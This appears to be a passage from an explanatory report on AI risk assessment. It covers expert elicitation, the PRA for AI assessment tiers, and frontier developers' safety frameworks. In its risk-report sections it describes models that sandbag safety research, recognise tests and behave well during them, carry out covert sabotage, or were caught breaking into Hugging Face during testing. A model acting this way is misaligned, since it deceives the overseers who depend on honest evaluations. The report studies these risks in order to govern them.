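*Structured elicitation* is a fixed procedure for collecting, comparing and combining expert judgements. The three best-known versions deal with disagreement in different ways.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, is meant to reduce disagreement without letting senior or talkative people dominate. In the hospital case, a facilitator would ask each expert privately how likely second readings are to stop, and why. The facilitator would then send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, collect revised answers, and repeat this until the answers stopped changing much. In an early RAND experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given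 amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, but by the end the highest was only about twice the lowest. Nobody knew the right answer, though, so the experts may have converged on a wrong one.

The IDEA protocol (*investigate*, *discuss*, *estimate* and *aggregate*) puts less emphasis on agreement. Each hospital expert would study the question and privately give the lowest and highest plausible chances that second readings stop, along with a best guess. The group would then see all the answers without names and discuss them. They might find, for example, that only some of them had counted a quick glance at a scan as a second reading. Each expert would then make a new private estimate, and the facilitator would average the results. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, so experts who still disagree are free to say so.

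Roger Cooke's *classical model* gives more weight to experts who judge their own uncertainty well. Before the real questions, experts answer test questions whose answers the facilitator knows or will soon learn. For each one, they give a low value that they think the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that they think it has only a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, the truth should fall outside a good expert's low-to-high range about twice.

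An expert's weight is the product of two scores:

weight = calibration × information

An expert's *calibration* score is the probability that someone whose stated percentages were accurate would do at least as badly by chance. An expert scores 0.62 if the truth falls outside their range four times in 20, twice on each side, and the other 16 true values split evenly around their middle estimate. The score drops to about 0.000001 if the truth falls outside the range 12 times in 20, also split evenly. The *information* score is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't get a high weight just by giving very wide ones. The facilitator can also ignore anyone whose calibration is below a chosen cut-off.

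A hospital team could use this method fairly easily. It could ask how many scans a particular hospital reread last month, then look up the answer. It could also start from existing health-care guidance, such as Bojke, Soares and Claxton (2021), *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making*.

For AI catastrophes, the method can use only short-term questions, because only those have answers, and in the tournament short-term accuracy had almost no relation to beliefs about long-term risk. Weighting those participants by accuracy would probably do little to settle the disagreement between the sceptics and those who were worried. Test questions could still identify assessors who are badly overconfident, and the experts who reviewed PRA for AI suggested adding calibration exercises before each assessment.

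The tournament gives stronger support for the simplest step, combining people's answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, though it didn't beat an algorithm that simply extended recent trends.

### What it costs to keep the highest estimate

PRA for AI adapts the Delphi method but ends it differently. Assessors first grade each scenario independently. If their grades differ significantly, they compare the assumptions behind them, which may reveal a pathway that somebody missed, and then revise their grades. They don't have to agree, and the team keeps the highest reasonable revised grade.

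Wisakanto and colleagues chose this rule to avoid underestimating risk. It has an advantage over averaging when one assessor is better informed. If one hospital assessor knows that rival companies already train their products on the system's readings, and the others don't believe it, an average would dilute the only estimate based on the facts. The tournament's questions about AI progress also support the rule somewhat, since both groups' estimates were too low on average. But participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so the highest answer isn't always the best.

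The drawback is that the result depends on the size of the team. Suppose the true chance of the worst hospital scenario is 0.05%, and assessors' estimates scatter normally around it on a logarithmic scale. If the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, about two-thirds of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. For five assessors, the expected highest estimate is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, or about 15 times the true chance. The table gives the results for other team sizes. Its last two columns use PRA for AI's scales for a scenario at severity level 3.

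| Assessors | Orders of magnitude above the mean | Chance reported | Likelihood level | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05% | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.18% | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.35% | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.7% | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.7% | 7 | 6 |

Nobody in this example is biased, and the system is the same in every row, but a careful company with ten assessors would report a risk two levels higher than a company with one. Discussion would help if it brought the estimates closer together. Halving the scatter would reduce the factor for five assessors from 15 to about 4. In the two studies of AI risk, though, discussion hardly brought people's estimates closer.

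The rule could also produce a grade that no assessor supports. Suppose one assessor estimates a 0.05% chance of 2,000 deaths and another estimates a 0.5% chance of 60 deaths, so both give the scenario risk level 4. If the team takes the highest severity and the highest likelihood separately, it records a 0.5% chance of 2,000 deaths, which is level 5.

This matters most when someone compares two systems. The public copy of the workbook is preset for a team, so the rule applies unless assessors change the setting. The code attached to each assessment shows whether a team or one person carried it out, but not the team's size. Readers have to look that up on the report card, and even then they can't correct for it without knowing how much the estimates varied.

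A team could be just as cautious without this problem by reporting the median and the range, then raising the grade by a fixed margin that is the same for every team. If one assessor had evidence that the others rejected, the report could describe that evidence next to the median. Readers would then see both the best estimate and how much caution the team had added.

### Who the assessor works for

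An assessor who works for the developer has a reason to prefer low grades, since a high one might delay a product their colleagues are building. Each choice in the table at the start of this section has a defensible answer that makes the system look safer, so the assessor can pick that answer every time without lying.

Psychologists have measured this kind of pressure in forensic assessment, which also grades danger on standard scales. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues hired more than a hundred forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same files on sexual offenders. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. On average, those who thought they were working for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous, and the gap was wider on the scale that left more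 to judgement. These experts had met their supposed employer only briefly, whereas an AI company's staff may depend on theirs for a salary and shares.

Wisakanto and colleagues warn that bad incentives could seriously degrade an assessment, and call independence crucial. But they note that internal auditors have more access to a system but less independence than external auditors. A developer could give outsiders that access, or let them choose the assessors and see each one's first grade.

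Keeping the highest estimate offers some protection, because a single worried assessor can raise the result. But the protection is weak if the developer chooses the assessors. The developer could appoint a smaller team, leave out the person most likely to object, or influence which estimates count as "reasonable".

### Language models as assessors

Language models can grade scenarios much faster than people can, which gives assessors a reason to use them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Steve Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimated parts of nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks using both a Delphi study with people and language models simulating experts. Agreement between the two groups would suggest that language models can stand in for people, but it wouldn't show that either group's estimates are right.

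Forecasting questions with known outcomes allow a harder test. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, collected predictions from 12 language models on 31 yes-or-no questions. They found no detectable difference in accuracy between the models' median prediction and that of a crowd of 925 people. However, the models were biased towards "yes". Their predictions averaged above 50%, but only about half of the events happened. A model with that bias would grade many scenarios too high. Those models date from 2023, so newer ones may be more accurate and may not share the bias. The questions also concerned the near future, so the result is a poor guide to how models would grade a catastrophe decades away.

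Several models don't necessarily give a team several independent opinions. Copies of one model may make the same mistakes, so their grades might agree closely, and a reader could take that for confidence. Before relying on a panel of models, a team could test them on questions with known answers and count how often they get the same ones wrong.

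## Choosing how deep an assessment goes

A thorough assessment of the hospital system would require radiologists, statisticians, people who know how hospitals buy software, and full access to the system. The company that makes it may have only two engineers and a month to do it. PRA for AI therefore has eleven assessment tiers, called *Assessment Maturity Levels* (AMLs), and assessors choose one before they start.

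Wisakanto and colleagues include tiers because organisations differ in the time, expertise and data they can spare, and because AI systems differ in how much harm they could do. These two reasons can favour different tiers. The deeper tiers are meant for high-stakes systems, but they can require more resources than a small organisation has or more time than an urgent decision allows. A start-up that sells a scan reader to 300 hospitals has a high-stakes system and little capacity, and PRA for AI leaves the start-up to weigh the stakes against its capacity.

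Choosing a sensible depth is also somewhat circular, because it requires knowing how much harm the system could do, which the assessment is meant to determine.

### Reading the code

Each tier has a three-digit code, and each digit stands for a separate choice.

| Digit | Value | What assessors do |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | Grade the ten groups of aspects |
| | 1 | Grade the groups, but consider the individual aspects in each |
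| | 2 | Grade the individual aspects |
| Second | 1 | Examine each item on its own (first-order analysis) |
| | 2 | Also examine how items interact in pairs (second-order analysis) |
| Third | 0 | Leave out the propagation operators |
| | 1 | Also check each scenario against the operators, the 26 named ways a risk can spread |

PRA for AI uses only ten of the twelve possible digit combinations, because it doesn't offer the operators to assessors who look only at groups. The eleventh tier, AML-008, is a group-level assessment with a narrower focus and doesn't follow the code.

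Wisakanto and colleagues recommend AML-120 as the most efficient tier for a standard assessment, and it is already selected in the copy of the workbook on PRA for AI's website.

The next table shows roughly how much work is involved if assessors pair items at the level they grade, write one scenario for every item and every pair, and check each scenario against all 26 operators. In practice, many pairs would yield no scenario and some items would yield several.

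| Tier | Items graded | Pairs | Operator checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML-010 | 10 groups | – | – |
| AML-020 | 10 groups | 45 | – |
| AML-110 | 10 groups, with 61 aspects in mind | – | – |
| AML-111 | 10 groups, with 61 aspects in mind | – | 260 |
| AML-120 | 10 groups, with 61 aspects in mind | 45 | – |
| AML-121 | 10 groups, with 61 aspects in mind | 45 | 1,430 |
| AML-210 | 61 aspects | – | – |
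| AML-211 | 61 aspects | – | 1,586 |
| AML-220 | 61 aspects | 1,830 | – |
| AML-221 | 61 aspects | 1,830 | 49,166 |

At five minutes per pair, an assessor would need under four hours for 45 pairs but about four working weeks for 1,830. At one minute each, the operator checks in AML-221 would take another twenty weeks. Nobody is likely to spend that long, so assessors at the deepest tier would have to dismiss most combinations at a glance, and the assessment's actual depth would depend on which ones they dismissed.

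### The hospital case at three depths

At AML-010, the assessors go through ten groups of aspects. Under "environment interaction", which includes how well a system understands sensor data, they might write that the system misreads some scans and that an audit finds the flaw within weeks. This is the mildest hospital scenario, with a 10% chance of five deaths. The assessors could easily overlook the number of hospitals, which belongs to the aspect "speed and scale" in another group.

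At AML-120, assessors explicitly consider speed and scale. They also pair environment interaction with operational affordances, so they look at the blind spot together with the fact that 300 hospitals share it. This could well lead them to the second scenario, in which the flaw goes unnoticed for a year and 60 patients die.

At AML-221, they have to check that scenario against the operators. They notice the shared second opinion when they consider correlation, and the doctors' fading skills when they consider entrainment. This leads them to the third scenario, in which 2,000 people die.

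Assessors therefore have to consider correlation between hospitals only in the four tiers whose codes end in 1, and the recommended tier isn't one of them. This is odd, given the importance that Wisakanto and colleagues attach to correlated failures. Assessors at AML-120 may still think of it, especially when they look at scale. But AML-121 seems a better default for a product that many institutions share. At a minute per check, it would add about 24 hours of work.

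### Why results from different tiers don't compare

In this example, assessments at all three tiers give risk level 4, because the matrix happens to assign that level to all three hospital scenarios. But suppose the AML-221 assessors consider entrainment and conclude that second readings have a 25% chance of stopping rather than 5%. The chance of the worst scenario then rises from 0.05% to 0.25%, and its risk level rises to 5. A team that assessed the same system at AML-010 would still report level 4.

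PRA for AI reports the highest level found, so extra analysis can raise the result but can't lower it, other things equal:

level after extra analysis = max(level before, highest level among the new scenarios)

Two equally dangerous systems can therefore get different levels because one team investigated more thoroughly. A developer who wanted a low level could choose a shallow tier, which would also save money.

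A shallow assessment can still be compared with a deep one when the shallow one gives the higher level. If a shallow assessment puts one system at level 6 and a deep assessment puts another at level 4, the first is probably riskier, since a deeper assessment would leave it at 6 or higher. If the levels are reversed, the levels alone aren't enough to tell which system is riskier.

Other things aren't always equal. For example, assessors checking the operators might lower a grade they had already given after learning that rival companies can't access the system's readings. The rule also applies mainly to the last two digits of the code, which add scenarios to an existing list. Changing the first digit changes how finely assessors divide up the danger, which can lower the level, as it did with the ten blind spots. An assessment at AML-210 could therefore produce a lower level than one at AML-110.

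The report card's separate columns and the tier code on each assessment, such as AML-120-v0.9.1-alpha-T, offer a partial remedy. Someone comparing an AML-120 report with an AML-121 report can ignore the operator columns and compare the others. But people are most likely to quote the overall maximum, which they can't compare across tiers.

### Who decides which systems get a closer look

An organisation using PRA for AI chooses the depth of its assessment based on its requirements and priorities and the system's characteristics. In other schemes, the depth depends less on the organisation's resources.

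In aviation, the depth of an assessment depends on how bad a failure would be, and a manufacturer can't choose a lighter level just because it is short of engineers. Wisakanto and colleagues point to Design Assurance Levels, which determine the safety measures an aircraft system needs. The strictest requirements include a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour.

In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights body with 46 member states, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It begins with a context-based risk analysis. The organisation doing the assessment looks at what the system is for, how it was built, where it will run and whom it could affect, which helps it decide whether to do a fuller assessment and how much effort to put in. The scan reader would probably get a fuller assessment, because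 it affects life-and-death decisions about patients who can't easily check its output.

The EU's Code of Practice allows a lighter assessment of a general-purpose model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company has already found acceptable. The company must see no materially different risk scenarios, find no higher scores on simple capability tests, and know of no other difference that would increase the risk. It can then skip some of the work, such as bringing in independent evaluators. But a mistake in assessing the reference model carries over to every model compared with it. If the first assessment missed a risk that both models share, the new model will look just as safe.

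European chemicals law sets the depth of a safety assessment by how much of a substance a company makes or imports each year. Ten tonnes requires a more detailed assessment than one tonne, and further tests apply at 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Tonnage is a crude guide to danger, but it is hard to dispute. The number of hospitals using an AI system could set the depth of its assessment in the same way.

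Nuclear analysts vary how far they follow the pathway to harm. A level 1 study estimates the chance of damage to the reactor core, level 2 adds how much radioactive material would escape, and level 3 adds the harm to people and land. Regulators often require the first two levels and less often the third.

| Scheme | Who sets the depth | On what evidence | When a system gets a second look |
|---|---|---|---|
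| PRA for AI | The organisation doing the assessment | Its needs and resources, and the system's characteristics | When a trigger that the organisation has set occurs |
| Aviation | The manufacturer, subject to the regulator's approval | The worst effect of a failure | When the design changes |
| HUDERIA | The organisation doing the assessment | The system's purpose, setting and likely effects on people | When the system or its setting changes |
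| EU Code of Practice | The company that provides the model | A comparison with a reference model | When the reference model no longer counts as safe, which gives the company six months to respond |
| EU chemicals law | Legislators | Tonnes per year | When the tonnage rises or authorities become concerned |
| Nuclear power | The national regulator | The kind of installation | At periodic reviews, typically every ten years |

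Most of these reassessments are for systems that have changed, rather than systems that somebody misjudged at the start. Wisakanto and colleagues want organisations to name someone responsible for starting the next assessment, and to define triggers such as a major update, a newly discovered exploit or a scheduled review. They also suggest tracking warning signs, such as a jump in a model's ability to deceive. In the hospitals, doctors may stop rereading the software's scans even though the software stays the same, so triggers based on updates or exploits wouldn't prompt a reassessment. A scheduled review might catch the problem, as might a rule to reassess the system when doctors reread less than a set share of scans.

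The shallow tiers of PRA for AI are less complete than the deep ones but no more cautious, which is a more basic difference from some of the older schemes. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on contaminated sites, for example, starts with a deliberately cautious estimate of how much of a pollutant people take in. If even that estimate is acceptable, assessors can reasonably stop. If it isn't, they can replace it with a more realistic calculation, which often shows a lower risk. In PRA for AI, a low level at AML-010 may only mean that the assessors didn't ask the right question. A shallow assessment can therefore justify a deeper one, but it is a poor reason to skip one.

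### Assessment tiers and risk tiers

An assessment tier determines how closely assessors examine a system. A *risk tier* depends on what they find, and determines what the developer has to do about it. The hospital system could get a standard assessment at AML-120 and end up in a high risk tier, or get the deepest assessment and end up in a low one.

Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, propose how to define such tiers for advanced AI. Their memo came out of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Wisakanto is one of its fifteen authors. The memo suggests tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", each with safeguards known in advance. Under this proposal, a developer who can't bring a system down to an acceptable tier shouldn't release it.

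Caputo and colleagues prefer to define each tier numerically, as the probability of a given harm. They think this could work for cyberattacks, because companies already report incidents and AI will probably cause small attacks before large ones. They doubt it can work for harms such as damage to people's rights or to the information they rely on, so for those they propose a set of representative scenarios. The full scenario marks the highest tier, and partial versions mark the lower ones.

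In the hospital case, the lowest tier might apply when a few hospitals drop second readings, the next when most hospitals have dropped them, and the highest when thousands of women have died. Regulators could check the first two conditions without estimating probabilities. But the highest tier would apply too late to prevent those deaths, so the lower tiers would need safeguards strong enough to stop the scenario before it got that far. Where scenarios don't work either, Caputo and colleagues use the system's capabilities instead.

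They want developers to classify a system repeatedly. The first classification is a forecast made before training, based on the planned computing power, data and design. Others follow during and after training, and again after release if the system becomes more capable or the world around it becomes more dangerous. Their examples of new dangers are a skilled new attacker and a new way round the safeguards. A decline in doctors' skills could also count, since it makes an unchanged system riskier. Repeated classification would give developers several chances to notice that they had put a system in the wrong tier.

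There are two ways to attach safeguards to a tier. Under a *risk budget*, the developer picks whichever safeguards lower the risk enough, and outsiders check the result. The maker of the scan reader could retrain it on more scans of older women or pay for independent second readings. Or a regulator could require the second readings whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues think the second approach may be better while it's hard to measure how much each safeguard helps, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk. They also argue that the public and governments, rather than companies, should decide how much risk is acceptable, because competition gives companies a reason to cut corners.

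Caputo and colleagues add a *safety buffer* to avoid putting a borderline system in too low a tier. This margin grows with the uncertainty of the measurement and the severity of the tier. A similar buffer for assessment depth, which they don't propose, would suit PRA for AI. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards from risk level 6. It could accept a 5 from an AML-221 assessment but treat a 5 from AML-010 as a 6 unless the developer paid for a deeper assessment. Developers would then have less to gain from choosing a shallow assessment. Setting the size of the margin would require assessing the same systems at several depths and recording how far the risk level rises.

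## How developers and governments use scenarios

AI developers have had something like risk tiers since 2023, when Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework. In such a framework, the developer identifies the capabilities a model would need to cause one of a few severe harms, and promises safeguards for any model that has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy.

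Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* differ mainly in how they set the thresholds at which a developer must act.

| Developer | Version | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, from 8 July 2026 | Four descriptions of what a model can do or how people use it |
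| OpenAI | 2, from 15 April 2025, under revision since August 2026 | "High" and "Critical" capability in three categories |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, from 17 April 2026 | Critical Capability Levels and, since April, Tracked Capability Levels |
| Meta | 2, from 7 April 2026 | "Moderate or lower", "high" and "critical" risk |

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes capability thresholds as specific abilities that matter to a threat scenario. Such a threshold replaces most of the grading in PRA for AI. The developer decides in advance that the harm is severe enough to matter, then tests whether the model has the abilities the scenario requires. The test covers only the first of the three factors that Wisakanto and colleagues multiply, the chance that the capability exists. The developer mostly settles the other two, misuse and resulting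 harm, by judgement when writing the threshold.

### From a scenario to a decision at Meta

Meta's process is easy to follow because it publishes some of its pass marks. One outcome Meta wants to prevent is a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In the threat scenario for this outcome, an AI system helps someone break into an organisation with ordinary security and steal its secrets or demand a ransom, much more cheaply or quickly than anyone could without advanced AI. To do this, the model might need to plan an intrusion without setting off alarms, or write malware that common security software misses.

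Meta first gives the model simple hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the puzzles in every category, Meta rates its risk "moderate or lower" and needs no harder tests. This is a cautious screen. If all the puzzles were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that succeeded on only 13% of attempts would reach the mark:

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

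A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional "high" rating, and Meta won't deploy it until it has taken harder tests. In one of these, the model attacks a simulated company network with many machines and standard defences. If it succeeds at least once in ten attempts without triggering an alert, the "high" rating stands. Meta then deploys the model only with safeguards that bring the risk down to "moderate or lower". The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk makes that decision.

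The weak point is how Meta decides that safeguards are good enough. Its example standard for biological weapons is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of dangerous questions, and at least 40% when someone uses known tricks to get round its safeguards. A model could therefore meet this standard while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the questions under attack. Meta says it may demand more in riskier cases, but a 60% failure rate seems hard to reconcile with its requirement for strong evidence that safeguards withstand attacks.

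Meta also doesn't say how many deaths count as "large-scale casualties" or how much money is a "significant" loss. PRA for AI at least gives numerical bounds for its severity levels.

### The "uniquely enable" test

Until April 2026, Meta set its thresholds by asking how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. According to the procedure quoted by Wccftech, Meta first checked whether the model was good enough at all the abilities the scenario required, and only then investigated whether it would uniquely enable the scenario.

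This test doesn't count help with things people can already do. Suppose 1,000 groups try to make a weapon and each has a 0.1% chance of success, so one is expected to succeed. If a model raises each group's chance to 0.5%, the expected number rises to five, even though the model hasn't uniquely enabled any of them. The test also gives developers an excuse: if two of them release equally capable models, each can say that the other's model would have helped just as much. Checking whether a model has all the required abilities also overlooks an attacker who already has nine out of ten and needs the model only for the last.

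The test has some merit, because textbooks and search engines also help people who want to do harm, and it is fair to judge a developer on the difference its own model makes. Meta's published argument is more general. Meta starts from outcomes because they stay the same while models change, and it wants scenarios it can simulate so that its decisions rest on evidence. These are good reasons to start from outcomes, but a developer can do so without requiring that a model be the only way to reach one.

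Meta has since replaced the "uniquely enable" test for most purposes. It now asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, meaning that the model would be a material factor in the outcome. It also compares the scenario with what people could do without general-purpose AI, so it can no longer discount a risk because a rival's model poses it too. Meta still uses the old test in one route to a "critical" rating, which applies when deploying a model could uniquely enable a scenario and no safeguard can reduce that risk enough.

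| Rating | Action before April 2026 | Action since then |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta calls the new version more rigorous. The criterion is more rigorous, since a model can contribute to many scenarios that it doesn't uniquely enable, and more models should now get a high rating. But a high rating no longer means that Meta withholds the model. Whether the change makes anyone safer depends on the safeguards, and therefore on that 40%.

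### Anthropic's thresholds and risk reports

Anthropic's four thresholds also come from threat models:

- The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon.
- It could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new one, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.
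- People rely on it heavily, and it has enough access and ability to deceive that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- It could automate research, for now meaning AI research, or speed it up dramatically.

Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model reaches one of these thresholds make a strong argument that the model won't cause the catastrophe in question. It sets no fixed test for most of the thresholds and leaves open what evidence the argument needs. This avoids relying on a test that is out of date by the time a model takes it. It also gives developers more freedom in how they argue, and Anthropic concedes that they may have very different ideas of a good argument.

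Even with precise wording, it is hard to tell when a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic would count AI research as dramatically faster if, among other conditions, progress doubled. If computing power and algorithms each normally improved threefold in a year, their combined gain would be ninefold, and doubled progress would mean an 81-fold gain in the same time. Somebody also has to judge how much of the increase was due to AI. Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admits it has been hard to apply. The *Financial Times* reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

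Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some cases, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

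Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months in place of the old promise. Each report must describe the company's threat models, evidence and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic concedes in the report that AI is putting the world at high risk but argues that its own models add little, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

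GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the policy as a flexible plan that depends on trust in Anthropic, and he objects that the company broke promises that people had relied on.

### One risk report, step by step

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes more than 60 pages to the third threshold. In its scenario, a *misaligned* model, one whose aims differ from what its developer intended, uses its position to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic divides its answer into eight claims. The table simplifies their wording and pairs some with a limitation Anthropic lists.

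| Question | Anthropic's answer | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Could the models do serious harm in secret? | They are unlikely to have strong covert abilities | They may be better at this than Anthropic believes |
| What about misalignment that Anthropic already knows of? | Expected harm is low | |
| Could a model be severely misaligned in general without anyone knowing? | Very unlikely | Models may realise more often than Anthropic thinks that they are in a test |
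| Could it be severely misaligned only in certain situations? | Expected harm is low | Such cases may be harder to find and more harmful than expected |
| Would safeguards prevent catastrophe from known or situational misalignment? | Likely | |
| Would they do so if the misalignment were general and hidden? | Somewhat likely | |
| Has Anthropic considered enough pathways? | Yes | |
| Could someone have misaligned a model on purpose? | The risk is low | |

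Anthropic considers the safeguards separately for different pathways. Some begin with its own staff using the model, and it distinguishes threats that people could still reverse from those they couldn't. It separately considers *diffuse sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks, for example in safety research, so that no single result looks suspicious. Other pathways begin with customers, and Anthropic thinks these are less likely to end in catastrophe. It then assesses each specific pathway before giving an overall judgement.

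The "very unlikely" in the third row rests on four weaker findings, each of which Anthropic words as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They come from experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of how those models behave. Several moderately good pieces of evidence can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't fail together. To take made-up figures, suppose there is a 20% chance that training produced a severely misaligned model. Tests would catch such a model 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 5%:

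(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.048

If the model can recognise the tests and behave well during them, the tests might catch it only 20% of the time. The chance then falls only to 17%, which is "unlikely" rather than "very unlikely" on the climate panel's likelihood scale. Experience with earlier models wouldn't help much if those models had also recognised their tests.

The seventh claim is the hardest to check because it concerns pathways nobody has described. Kaplan and Garrick would have put them under "other" and given them a probability. Anthropic argues that its threat modelling is sufficient and lists sudden changes in models' abilities or tendencies among its limitations.

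The report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's model, of the assessment. Claude may well notice gaps, but a misaligned model would have a reason to approve of this document, so outside readers matter more here. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR has questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk reporting but agreed that the risk is low.

### When a developer can't rule a capability out

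Anthropic's report argues that a danger is unlikely, whereas OpenAI had to decide in August 2026 what to do about one that tests hadn't ruled out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a model called Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capability. Under OpenAI's framework, a model has this capability if it can, with little or no human guidance, find unknown flaws in secure systems or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets.

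Before it had a final result, OpenAI paused work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules, and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before release. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model reached the threshold.

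Acting when a risk can't be ruled out is a sensible precaution, especially for cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains why it is difficult to set the threshold for acting. Defenders fix old flaws while new ones appear, so an ability that seems extreme now may be routine later. Finding a flaw also takes the same skill whether one wants to repair it or exploit it.

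But the framework mostly covered what a model could do after its release. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this incident and the Astra findings had made stronger safeguards during training more urgent. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before moving from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI had also introduced *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, and held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

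Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments combine early-warning tests with a search for risks, a wider analysis of the model's capabilities and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels alongside its Critical Capability Levels in some areas. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes this as an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

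### Harms that rarely get a scenario

The four developers concentrate on much the same dangers.

| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control and automated AI research | Slow societal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Two thresholds | No separate threshold | Two thresholds | None |
| OpenAI | Tracked | Tracked | AI self-improvement tracked | None since it dropped persuasion in 2025 |
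| Google DeepMind | Critical levels | Critical levels | One combined area | Harmful manipulation comes closest |
| Meta | Three outcomes | Three outcomes, including mass scams | Two outcomes | Loss of human oversight, for further study |

The developers give similar reasons for leaving out slow harms. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Meta's four criteria overlap heavily with these. Meta accepts that gradual harms can also be catastrophic, but leaves them to its other safety processes. Anthropic likewise refers to its usage rules and its research on social effects, and wants to keep the policy focused.

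The hospital case would do badly on Meta's criteria. Its pathway is plausible, but 2,000 deaths over several years may not count as catastrophic, doctors missed clots long before AI, and for the first few years hospitals could fix the problem by bringing back second readings. However, Meta's framework includes the mechanism in a list of scenarios that need more research. It describes people depending on AI for so long that they lose their skills and nobody can step in when a system malfunctions, and it says that assessing this will require new kinds of tests and monitoring.

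That is a fair reason to exclude it from a pre-release test, which examines the model and not the hospitals, but a poor reason to have no scenario at all. Meta already handles a similar difficulty with loss of control. It can't list every way an uncontrolled AI system might do harm, so its scenarios end earlier, when people lose the ability to test or monitor a model. A developer could likewise end a hospital scenario at the point where too few radiologists remain to take over, and ask its customers for staffing numbers.

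OpenAI drew more direct criticism for dropping persuasion, which it said didn't meet its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agrees that society has to deal with much of the problem but doesn't think this excuses the company. He points to OpenAI's earlier "Critical" level, which described content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their interests. AI News reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical level in September 2025 for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

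### What the EU asks for

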